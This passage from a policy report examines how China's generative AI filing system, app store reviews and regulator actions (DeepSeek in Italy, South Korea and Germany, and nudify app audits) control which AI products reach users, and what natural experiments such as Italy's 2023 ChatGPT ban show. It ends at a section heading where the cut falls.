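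Zhang's description better fits how most products built on filed models reach the market. A company that calls a filed model now does little more than register with a local office, and hundreds have done so. Nothing in the published descriptions of this application registration suggests scrutiny comparable to that of a filing. Sheehan's account is the better guide to how the models themselves reach the market, and it implies that a filing is in practice a licence.

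### Apple's two-year wait

Lawyers can describe the procedure in general, but they rarely discuss clients. Apple Intelligence is the best-documented case of a single product going through the system, because journalists followed nearly every step.

Apple Intelligence reached users in the United States in 2024 and Europe in 2025, but still not in China, according to InternetUA's *Китай схвалив використання ШІ від Alibaba в iPhone* (2026). In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* cites reports from the time that Alibaba would supply the main system and Baidu a smaller part. Late in 2025 a feedback form for Chinese users appeared on Apple's website.

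On 31 March 2026, a new settings entry, "Apple Intelligence and Siri", appeared on some iPhones in mainland China and soon vanished, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). Apple blamed a software fault. *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* (Ma, 2026) reports that the fault briefly let people download and activate AI models that Apple normally offers only in other regions.

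The mistake showed that phones in China could download the foreign models and switch them on, and that Apple's own software normally prevented this. The CAC didn't have to block anything, because Apple, which had shops and customers in the country, kept its own product out. When its software failed, Apple fixed the problem within hours. Gatekeeper theory would predict this of a company with so much to lose. The episode is weak evidence about demand, since nobody published how many people had turned the features on.

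The CAC published Apple's filing on 15 July, together with those of Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and ZTE's Nubia brand. According to Caixin, these were the first AI services made specifically for smartphones that the regulator had cleared. 新浪网's *国行苹果AI功能完成备案,合作方包括巴巴* (2026) dates all seven filings to 8 July, although it credits the list to the wrong ministry. If that date is right, officials probably decided on phone services as a group, since seven companies are unlikely to have satisfied their examiners on the same day by chance. Part of Apple's wait may then have been for officials to start clearing phone services at all. Its Chinese rivals weren't waiting in the same way, however, because they had built AI features into their phones well before, as MacRumors points out.

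Apple still could not launch after the filing, because it also needed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to add Alibaba's models to the permits that allow particular iPhones onto Chinese networks. The ministry had done so by mid-October, about three months after the filing, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*. Apple released a test version to developers on 4 November. By 1 December it had released a third, and the public release was due later that month, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

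The filing system may not explain the whole delay. The official notice gives no application date, so outsiders can't tell whether the review was slow or the application was late. Apple also staggers releases elsewhere, as its later launch in Europe shows. By March 2026, however, Apple named the regulatory process as the cause.

In the test version of iOS 27.3, Siri passes some requests to Qwen, which also answers questions about photographs and documents and writes original text on request, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) reports that users can choose whether to turn Qwen on and what to share with it. The test version also includes live translation, summaries of emails and notifications, and a tool that removes objects from photographs. It lacks the more conversational "Siri AI",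 the image generator Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji, which makes custom emoji.

This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the content standard. A model has little room to produce a forbidden opinion when it translates a sentence or shortens an email, but much more in open-ended writing, which a filed Chinese model handles in the Chinese version. However, some of the missing features were new in 2026, and Apple may have held them back for other reasons.

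None of the provisions described above bars a foreign model by name. Foreign models seem to be excluded because a service needs a filed model and, in practice, officials decide which models to accept. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support and might become the first foreign company that Beijing allowed to run one there. The report, relayed in *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026), relies on three unnamed people and leaves unclear how Apple's model would divide the work with Qwen and Baidu's technology. If the report is correct, a foreign developer can gain approval by building a separate model for the Chinese market and taking a Chinese partner.

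Apple could bear that burden and the wait because it still had phones to sell. Its iPhone shipments in China rose 24.4% year over year in the second quarter of 2026, while the overall market shrank, according to figures MacRumors cites. None of the AI features had officially reached Chinese customers by then. A company whose only product is a chatbot would have no other sales during the wait, so the same procedure would put much more pressure on it to accept whatever officials suggest or to build on a model already on file with them.

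## Official counts and enforcement records

Official figures show that the number of generative AI services filed in China has risen about twentyfold in under three years. The two earliest totals below come from Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and the rest from CAC notices or summaries of them, including Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

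| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given |
| August 2024 | 188 | not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations have grown faster than filings. At the end of 2024 there was about one registered application for every three filed services, and by October 2026 there were about three for every four. This fits the prediction that companies would turn to models already on the list, although DeepSeek's release of a strong, cheap model in January 2025 could also explain it.

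The totals also never fall. Each recent total equals the previous one plus the new filings, even though the rules require companies to deregister services they withdraw. So the figure of 1,245 is best read as the number of services that have ever completed filing, including any that have since closed.

### The missing denominator

The CAC publishes only the services that pass two rounds of review. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), a Chinese guide to filing by 崔星璐 and colleagues, describes these rounds. The provincial office tests the service first, and the CAC then tests it again after consulting other authorities, including the police. Officials in either round can send an application back.

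In Beijing, screening starts before a company can formally apply. The company submits a short description of its model, waits in a queue and takes an on-site test. The local office gives it the application form only if it passes. Even a published refusal rate would therefore leave out companies that gave up before getting the form.

Application registration leaves a similar gap. According to the guide, the provincial office tests the product and can return the application, so registration is more than the simple recording its name suggests. The main relief for the company is not having to write a security assessment report.

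Without a count of applications, people have compared filings with the number of models known to exist. By one estimate from 2024, developers had filed about 45% of 305 known Chinese models, or roughly 137. The estimate doesn't separate models that officials refused from those that were unfiled for other reasons. Some developers were probably still waiting, since a filing typically takes two to five months, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*. Others had built models for research, internal use or foreign customers and did not need to file. Still others may have ignored the rule.

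A later comparison gives a lower figure. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported that Chinese developers had released 1,509 models by late July 2025. In the same week, a CAC official put completed filings at more than 490, about a third of that number.

The fall from 45% to a third may come from the units being counted rather than from a stricter regulator or worse compliance. Qian found that a filing covers a whole family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. If the count of releases treats them as two models, the ratio falls every time a company with a filing releases a new version. A company that had filed its only service and released ten versions of the model would appear to be 10% compliant.

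### What researchers found in the records

Two studies have used the CAC's published records to survey the Chinese industry. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* gathered 3,739 records in April 2025, 3,234 from the older deep synthesis procedure and 505 from the newer one for generative AI. The 505 probably includes both filings and application registrations, because the CAC counted only 439 filings two months later. Anyone comparing totals from different authors has to check whether they combine the two.

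A typical record lists the tool's name, owner, province and approval date, with a short description. It does not include the number of users, the most important figure for studying whether registries constrain use. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records, the Australian design company Canva had five, and DeepSeek had three, although DeepSeek's models were among the most widely used in the country.

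The names may also overstate how many different models Chinese companies offer. Trivium found 971 records that described a "large model" and suspected that most were lightly adapted copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

The records offer some evidence on one prediction of gatekeeper theory, that lists most constrain large firms with a local presence. All of China's major technology companies had registered at least one tool, so they take part in the system. The registrations don't show whether every product these companies offer is on the list.

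Trivium identified only 13 foreign multinationals, with 19 records between them, about 0.5% of the total. Nearly all of their tools, such as IKEA's shopping assistant, supported an existing business. According to 崔 and colleagues, the first products from foreign companies to complete the newer filing procedure included assistants from Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo. None of these assistants is a general chatbot that competes with DeepSeek.

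The filing rules may have kept the foreign chatbots out, but their owners had their own reasons to stay away. OpenAI, for example, moved to block access to its API from mainland China in July 2024. The records don't show whether officials turned a company down or the company never wanted to enter.

Qian's study is larger, with more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. The data miss military research, services that the filing rules exempt, and nearly all updates. Qian reports that only a few developers refiled when they updated their models, all in 2022 and 2023.

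In its official notices, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026, though more than 1,100 services were already listed. Yet 崔 and colleagues warn that a provider who makes a major change without reporting it may be treated as having filed falsely. Either officials consider very few updates major, or companies aren't reporting the major ones. In both cases, the names on the list go out of date in the way Hadfield described.

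Subsidies also make the counts harder to interpret, because a rise may reflect payments to companies rather than enforcement. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum reward for filing from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Qian found that dozens of cities offer one-off payments, and thinks the payments are large enough to influence where companies operate and whether they prioritize filing. Local governments also use the totals to advertise themselves. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's 200-odd filed models, 30% of the national total, as an industrial achievement.

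Some of the money goes to buyers. Xiamen refunds businesses up to 30% of what they spend on filed models to build agents or offer model services, capped at 2 million yuan a year, according to 崔 and colleagues. A company that chooses an unfiled model can't claim this refund, so the list can shift demand as well as supply.

### The 2026 enforcement campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI. By early July, local offices had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to the CAC's notice on the first phase. The first target named was failure to file or register. The others were weak safety filters, missing labels on AI-generated content, and data poisoning, which means planting false material for models to absorb.

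The CAC did not say how many of the 14,000 products fell under each heading. If one in a hundred had failed to file, that would be 140 products, but one in ten would be 1,400, nearly as many as the 1,586 filed services and registered applications on the list at the end of June.

The count is also hard to interpret because a single platform can host thousands of agents, and each agent might count as a product even if only the platform needs a filing. The notice also doesn't give separate figures for products that officials removed and products that only had to be corrected.

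The campaign does show that compliance had been far from complete. Almost three years after the rules took effect, unfiled services were common enough for the CAC to make them a national target. A year earlier, in 2025, officials in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without having filed or registered, 崔 and colleagues report. The officials gave them a deadline to do so.

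The Jiangsu figures also allow a very rough estimate of compliance. The province accounted for about 5% of Trivium's records. If it had the same share of the 672 services and applications on the national list in June 2025, about 33 of them were in Jiangsu. Officials found 92 there that were not on the list, so compliance would be roughly a quarter.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Most of Trivium's records come from the older procedure, and the officials surely didn't find every unfiled service. The estimate also counts a tiny website the same as a popular chatbot, so compliance measured by use was probably much higher.

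By September, officials had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps in the campaign's second phase, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The drop from 14,000 in the first phase doesn't show that companies had started to comply, because the second phase had different targets. The CAC's notice on it lists targets such as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, but not failure to file. The second count also leaves out agents, which the first included.

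Comparing the number of new entries before and after April is a better way to look for an effect on filing. The figures for early 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and a later entry in the same series. Those for July and August come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Those for November and December 2025 are the difference between two published totals.

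| Period | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 73 | 35 |
| November–December 2025 | 137 | 129 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |

Filings rose by two-thirds between March–April and May–June, but it is doubtful that the campaign caused the increase. A filing takes two to five months, so many of the services that finished in May and June must have applied before the campaign began or very soon after. The last two months of 2025 also brought more new filings than any later period, though no such campaign was under way.

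The case is stronger for registrations. They take two or three months, so a campaign that began in April should have affected them from about July, which is when they began to rise sharply. September and October 2026 together had more than six times as many registrations as the same months of 2025. Huawei's app store also gave app developers a new reason to register by adding a specific check for filings. Better models to build on and local subsidies could account for part of the rise, and the official figures don't separate these causes.

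### Penalties for not filing

Public cases against named companies for failing to file are rare. In the clearest case, from 2024, the CAC's Chongqing branch named Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites, for offering access to ChatGPT without a safety assessment. Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that officials summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable the access immediately.

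In most other cases the provider is anonymous. 崔 and colleagues describe a Zhejiang company's face-swapping app that was removed from sale after launching without a security assessment. In Shanghai, officials made three websites take down their generative AI functions, and the websites later restored them, still without an assessment. These were the city's first penalty cases under the Interim Measures. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports penalties against four more providers, under both the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law.

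Many penalties against AI companies are unrelated to the list. Digital Watch's *Fake DeepSeek and ChatGPT services draw penalties in China* describes an unfair-competition case that the market regulator brought against a Shanghai company for running a fake ChatGPT service on WeChat. Officials in Chongqing penalised another platform because it lacked proper security and content controls, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Counting such cases as enforcement of the filing rules would make that enforcement look much heavier than it is.

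The penalties are mild for a first offence. Where no other law sets a punishment, the Interim Measures let officials issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. A small operator could reasonably decide to launch at once and file only if an inspector notices, as the services in Jiangsu were able to do. A large company has more to lose from a suspension or a quarrel with its regulator.

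The public cases fit this pattern, since the identifiable offenders are mostly small. They are weak evidence for it, though, because officials may settle problems with large companies privately.

Some companies fail to file because they misunderstand the rules, rather than as a calculated risk. 崔 and colleagues list several common misunderstandings. Some companies think that a public test version doesn't count as a service to the public. Others use a filed model and believe that registration is enough, but they have trained the model further and need their own filing. More inspections would catch these companies, but clearer rules might bring them onto the list more cheaply.

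### Registers that officials don't use as a gate

Britain, the United States and the European Union have registers that rely on organisations to report their own systems, and no official tests each system before it goes into use. These registers give some idea of how complete a list becomes when organisations face few consequences for omitting a system.

The UK government asks public bodies to use its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to describe tools that significantly influence decisions about people or interact directly with the public. It made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, as a policy rather than a law. By January 2025 the public site held only 33 records, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. The National Audit Office had earlier found that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed were using AI. 33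 records looks low for a whole government, but some of the uses in the survey would fall outside the standard, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a completion rate.

US federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020, and guidance from April 2025 kept this as an annual requirement. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of the 20 had given complete information for every use. The auditors knew which agencies owed an inventory but had no independent list of the AI systems in each agency, so a missing system would have been harder to detect than an incomplete entry.

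Registration in the EU's database comes closer to being a condition of operating. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must register them before putting them on the market, but no official has to approve the entry. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Providers initially decide whether their systems are high-risk, so there is no independent list of expected entries to check the database against.

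## App stores: removals, rejections and outside audits

App stores can refuse to carry a product, which the self-reported registers in Britain and the United States can't do. In most countries, Apple's store is the only ordinary way to install an app on an iPhone. Android users can install apps from elsewhere, but outside China most of them rely on Google's store. A rule that both companies enforce therefore reaches most phones.

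### How a store enforces a list

Enforcement starts with the documents developers must provide. The Chinese phone maker Huawei requires developers to complete a state filing for an app before submitting it to its AppGallery store, according to its list of qualifications. For some apps, developers must also send a security assessment report to the authorities through a government website and upload it to the store. Huawei cites the generative AI rules for this requirement.

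The store then reviews the app itself. Reviewers can reject it or ask for changes first. Huawei warns developers that its published requirements aren't exhaustive and that the review result prevails, so an app with all the required documents can still be rejected.

Apple and Google run a separate storefront for each country, so they can withdraw an app in one country and keep offering it in others. Apple's guidelines require an app to obey the law everywhere the developer offers it, so an app may lose one market after a complaint from that market's regulator. Stores can also recheck apps they approved long ago.

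Reviewers still miss a lot, because many AI apps are little more than an interface to a model on somebody else's server. The developer can change the model or its settings without submitting a new version of the app. *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, found that an app in Apple's store called Uncensored AI turned a picture of a clothed woman into one of her topless. The app ran on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, but Grok's own app refused to undress women in the group's tests. A reviewer therefore could not have worked out what Uncensored AI could produce just from knowing which model it used. The developer said they were surprised that the model could do this, tightened the moderation settings, renamed the app and kept using Grok.

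People can still bypass the app stores by using websites or installing apps from elsewhere, although Apple keeps some control over apps installed this way on iPhones. In October 2026, Apple announced that it would block apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation from alternative distribution as well as from its own store.

Apps stay on people's phones after a store removes them. When Apple and Google removed apps during the research for the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), the copies on the test phones kept working. If an app has a million users and gains 20,000 more each month, removing it for two months prevents at most 40,000 installations, and the million existing users can keep using it. Coverage is therefore high for an app that nobody has installed yet and low for an established one.

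### Filing checks in China's stores

Apple enforced China's generative AI rules two weeks before they took effect. Around 1 August 2023, it removed ChatGPT-style apps, reportedly more than 100, from its China store. The developer of OpenCat, one of the removed apps, published the notice from Apple. In it, Apple said the app was associated with ChatGPT, which did not have the permits it needed to operate in China.

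Apple was acting as what Kraakman calls a bouncer, because it only had to check whether an app depended on a service that lacked permission. Most of the developers could do little about it because they were reselling or repackaging an OpenAI model. People with an Apple account registered in another country could still download the apps.

Apple began asking all new apps for proof of a state internet filing later that year. Chinese Android stores had required the same proof since at least 2017, according to MacRumors' *Apple Adopts Tighter Chinese App Store Rules, Closing Foreign App Loophole* (2023). For six years, then, a foreign developer without the filing could reach Chinese iPhones but not most Chinese Android phones. Apple enforced the rule long after its local rivals did, even though it has more to lose in China than almost any other foreign company.

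The checks became specific to AI in 2026. Huawei's new check for filings also covers the labels required on AI-generated content, according to the CAC's July notice on its enforcement campaign. Xinhua reported that by September the Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo stores were all vetting developers more strictly and rechecking apps already on sale. Both accounts come from the regulator, which had an interest in showing that its campaign was working, and neither gives the number of apps the stores rejected.

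Apple followed in November 2026 with a compliance page for apps in mainland China, described in TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The page covers chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that edit voices or faces. Developers must provide the compliance information when they submit new apps, and by 31 January 2027 for existing apps. Those who use another company's technology may also have to upload an agreement showing they have permission to use it.

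The last requirement could matter most, because a small developer can easily claim a supplier it doesn't have. Apple can use an agreement to check that claim on paper, but not to check which model answers the user's questions a month later.

It is unclear from the page what will happen to apps that miss the deadline. A year earlier, Apple told developers worldwide in *Upcoming Requirements* to answer new age-rating questions by 31 January 2026 or face an interruption when submitting updates. If Apple treats the Chinese deadline the same way, an app with no filing would stay in the store in its current version, and the developer could still change the model on the server. Removal would be a much harsher penalty. Until the deadline passes, the page can show what Apple asks for but not how many unfiled apps Apple stops.

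An outsider could measure that fairly easily by taking the hundred most popular AI apps in a Chinese store and looking each one up in the CAC's notices. Repeating this in February 2027 would show whether the share without an entry had fallen. Some apps would need careful matching, because the name in the store may differ from the name in the filing.

### DeepSeek's app in Italy, South Korea and Germany

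European and Korean regulators acted against DeepSeek within weeks of its app reaching the top of the download charts in January 2025. They objected to how the company handled personal data, and none of them had a list of approved chatbots.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January. The next day, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, after the app had gone, the authority formally ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The order had no end date. At first, people in Italy could still open DeepSeek's website, and those who had already installed the app could still use it.

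South Korea's regulator recommended suspending the DeepSeek app, and DeepSeek agreed. New downloads stopped on 15 February 2025, but the website and installed copies kept working. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and that what they typed went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned on 28 April, after 72 days.

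Use of the app in South Korea fell sharply before the suspension. About 1.2 million people in the country used it in the last full week of January, more than any other chatbot app except ChatGPT, according to the analytics company Wiseapp. Mobile Index, another Korean analytics service, counted roughly 190,000 users on 28 January and 75,000 on 4 February, eleven days before the suspension. Comparing late January with late February would therefore be misleading, because the fall had mostly happened before the suspension began.

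The Korean suspension had a clearer effect on DeepSeek than on its users. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy to get back into the stores while it was losing users in Korea every day. In Italy, it denied that the law applied to it. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show why DeepSeek responded differently, but it may have helped that the Korean regulator offered it a way to return.

Berlin's data protection commissioner tried a third approach. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, and she had no power to compel the Hangzhou developer. In June she turned to intermediaries with offices in Europe, as gatekeeper theory recommends, and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires platforms to examine such reports promptly but leaves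 the decision to them. Neither company announced a removal in the following months.

### What auditors found when they tested the stores

The DeepSeek cases involved a well-known app. A ban on a kind of behaviour is harder for stores to enforce because someone has to find the apps that engage in it. The best evidence is on "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Apple and Google both prohibit them.

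Auditors can test such a ban by searching the store, downloading the apps that come up and trying them. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026, used search terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and a list of apps from the broadcaster CNBC. The testers uploaded pictures of AI-generated women and asked each app to undress them. The group repeated the test twice that year with different searches. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reported on a separate test by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who examined apps that swap one person's face onto another's body.

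| Audit | How the auditors chose apps | Apps that failed | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Searches for forbidden terms, plus a list from CNBC | 47 on Apple, 55 on Google | Apple removed 27, Google 31 |
| April 2026 | Top 10 results for seven terms | 18 of 46 on Apple, 20 of 49 on Google | Apple removed 15, Google 7 |
| October 2026 | Top 15 results for 14 terms, from accounts for a 13-year-old boy | 135 across both stores | Apple revised its rules, Google suspended apps and restricted searches |
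| Cornell and Georgetown | 155 face-swapping apps | 109 | Not reported |

The January figures add up to 102, but 38 apps were in both stores, so there were 64 different ones. The totals also can't be read as a trend, because the October search used twice as many terms as the April one and looked further down the results. It would have found more apps even if the stores had changed nothing.

The April failure rate of about 40% is the share of results that failed when somebody deliberately looked for problems, and it would be far lower for apps in general. The Cornell and Georgetown figure is more informative because the researchers tested a whole type of product. Of 155 face-swapping apps, 70% could make the forbidden images and another 16 refused only some of the attempts, which leaves at most 30 that refused consistently.

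The count depends partly on how strictly one reads the rules. The Tech Transparency Project included apps that could show a woman in a bikini, because Google bans apps that degrade or objectify people. A lawyer for one such app, Reface, replied that Google had investigated it after the January report and found it fully compliant. The count also probably misses apps that offered their worst tools only to subscribers, because the group's testers used only free features in January and April.

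Still, the audits leave little doubt that forbidden apps were easy to find. In April, both stores ran advertisements for them in some search results and suggested search terms that led to more. By October, both had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the testers found plenty of offending apps with bland searches such as "AI photo editor" and "AI kiss".

Parental controls made little difference either. One account in each store was limited to apps rated suitable for a 13-year-old but could still download dozens of these apps. Both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their own products, and many of the developers had reported inaccurately.

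Some apps became more restrictive. DreamFace and RemakeFace produced nudes when tested in January, but nothing more revealing than a bikini in April. The Polish developer of a dressing-up app released a stricter Android version within days of hearing from the group, and said the iPhone version needed more work. These changes prevent some harm but don't count as removals, so the number of apps removed understates what the audits achieved.

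### Whether stores act without being prompted

App stores are probably the most effective control on which AI products reach consumers. Apple removed a whole class of ChatGPT apps from its China store at about the same time, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from app stores in Italy within a day of a regulator's first letter. A store can also get an app changed without removing it. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026) reports that Apple warned xAI earlier in 2026 that it would remove Grok if the app kept producing sexual deepfakes. Apple approved an updated version only after xAI had added safeguards.

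Critics reply that the stores act only after outsiders identify offending apps, and the timing of the removals supports them. Apple and Google took down dozens of apps after the January report and more after the April one. In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). Apple removed several within days, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). Apple announced its stricter rules in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the third report.

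This pattern partly reflects what outsiders can see, because the public hears about removals that follow a newspaper story but never sees the apps that reviewers reject. Apple says that in the previous year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Those totals cover every kind of app, so they don't show how many nudify apps Apple caught by itself or what share it stopped. But testers found many of these apps three times in one year using a search box and a few free downloads, which suggests that Apple's own searches were not thorough.

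Campaigners' preferred explanation is money. The 135 apps in the October report earned $3.9 billion in total, from all their features, including ordinary photo editing. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that Apple and Google made that whole sum, but they take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share could not have been much above $1.2 billion. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, which puts the stores' cut at $35 million or less, a trivial sum for either company. Kraakman's theory relies on gatekeepers who gain little from misconduct, and on these figures Apple and Google mostly fit that description.

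The effort needed to find violations is a more convincing explanation. To enforce the ban on its own initiative, a store would have to test every photo editor and face-swapping app with the right prompts, then test it again whenever the developer changed something on the server. Apple's October rules forbid developers to hide features during review and switch them on after approval, but they don't help reviewers find hidden features. Sherman cites a *Wired* investigation that found, some weeks after Apple announced those rules, a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes.

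Each reading is right about a different kind of list. App stores act quickly and thoroughly when someone gives them a name or asks for a document, as in China, but they are poor at finding banned behaviour themselves. Grok fits the prediction about checks based on names, because Apple's threat led xAI to change its own app but didn't stop Uncensored AI from using the same model to digitally undress women.

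## Natural experiments: what users did when AI services were blocked

When Apple and Google removed DeepSeek's app in Italy, people could still open its website. Two years earlier, Italians had lost all official access to ChatGPT for four weeks. The ChatGPT block gave researchers a *natural experiment*, an event they did not arrange but can study almost as if they had.

Researchers usually compare the change in the blocked country with the change in similar countries over the same dates. Suppose developers in the blocked country publish 100 pieces of code a week before the block and 97 after it, while their neighbours go from 100 to 102. The estimated effect is a loss of five pieces a week, not three, because the neighbours' increase suggests that output would otherwise have risen to 102.

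The comparison is credible if the behaviour under study followed similar trends in the countries before the block, and if the block was unexpected and imposed for reasons unrelated to that behaviour. It can mislead if another event, such as a public holiday, occurs in only one of the countries, or if people in the neighbouring countries work closely with those who lost access. It is also harder to interpret if many people get round the block, because the estimate then measures the block's effect on the average person, which is smaller than the effect of losing the service.

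### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order had the effect of a blocklist with one entry, which OpenAI enforced on its own product by cutting off users with Italian internet addresses the next day. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

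Italy's block on ChatGPT is well suited to research because it came without warning, was imposed over privacy concerns rather than for reasons related to work, and affected a service that already had many Italian users. Those users also had few equivalent services to switch to, since Google did not open its rival chatbot, Bard, to Europeans until July.

Two teams studied software developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the ban was still in force, and later replaced them with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed developers for much longer. A third team studied financial analysts, first in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative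 AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) and then in a journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025).

| Study | People compared | Period | Result during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | 1,786 developers in Italy, 6,407 in Austria and France | About two weeks | Software releases by developers who listed an organisation fell by about half for two working days |
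| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before the ban and four after | No significant change in overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 21,151 developers in Italy, 66,871 in France and Portugal | 16 weeks | Output fell by 6.4% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, working paper | 177 analysts covering 112 Italian companies, about a third of them based in Italy | January to April 2023 | The likelihood of issuing a forecast fell by 10.9% |

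Kreitmeir and Raschky's first result was a fall in releases, or finished versions of a program. In the affected group, about 2.4% of developers published a release on a given day, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. They summarised this as a 50% fall in developers' output, which overstates the effect because releases are rare and broader measures of activity did not change significantly. Developers who listed no organisation were unaffected.

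In the second version, newer GitHub users became slightly more productive for a few days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that wrong answers from early ChatGPT may have been wasting beginners' time, and cite a test in which it got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong. That explanation gives little reason to expect the same result from a block on today's coding models.

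Bonabi and colleagues found the reverse. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while it barely changed among the most experienced quarter. The two teams used different countries for comparison and defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone did any work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much work each person did per week.

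The longer study is the better guide to a lasting block, because four days is a short time in a software project. But its weekly results are uneven. Compared with the week before the ban, output was down about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Rerouting could explain the recovery but not the second fall. Italy's 25 April holiday fell on a Tuesday that year, so some of the second fall may be due to Italians also taking the Monday off. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for public holidays, but that wouldn't capture an extra day's leave.

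None of these GitHub figures measures whether anyone used ChatGPT. A developer whose output didn't change may have found another way to reach ChatGPT or may never have needed it. Bertomeu and colleagues came closer to measuring use in their study of analysts. Using AI-text detection, they found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. This comparison is a strong design because news about a company reaches both groups. The effect was larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted, as we would expect if the ban caused it.

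This is the best evidence that the Italian block reduced AI use, but it covers only about 60 analysts in Italy and doesn't measure what share of their use the block prevented.

Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies with high exposure to AI underperformed those in companies with low exposure by around 9% during the ban, although the Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. The exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, so investors seem to have worried at least as much about future regulation as about a month without ChatGPT.

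### How a block can leak and still have an effect

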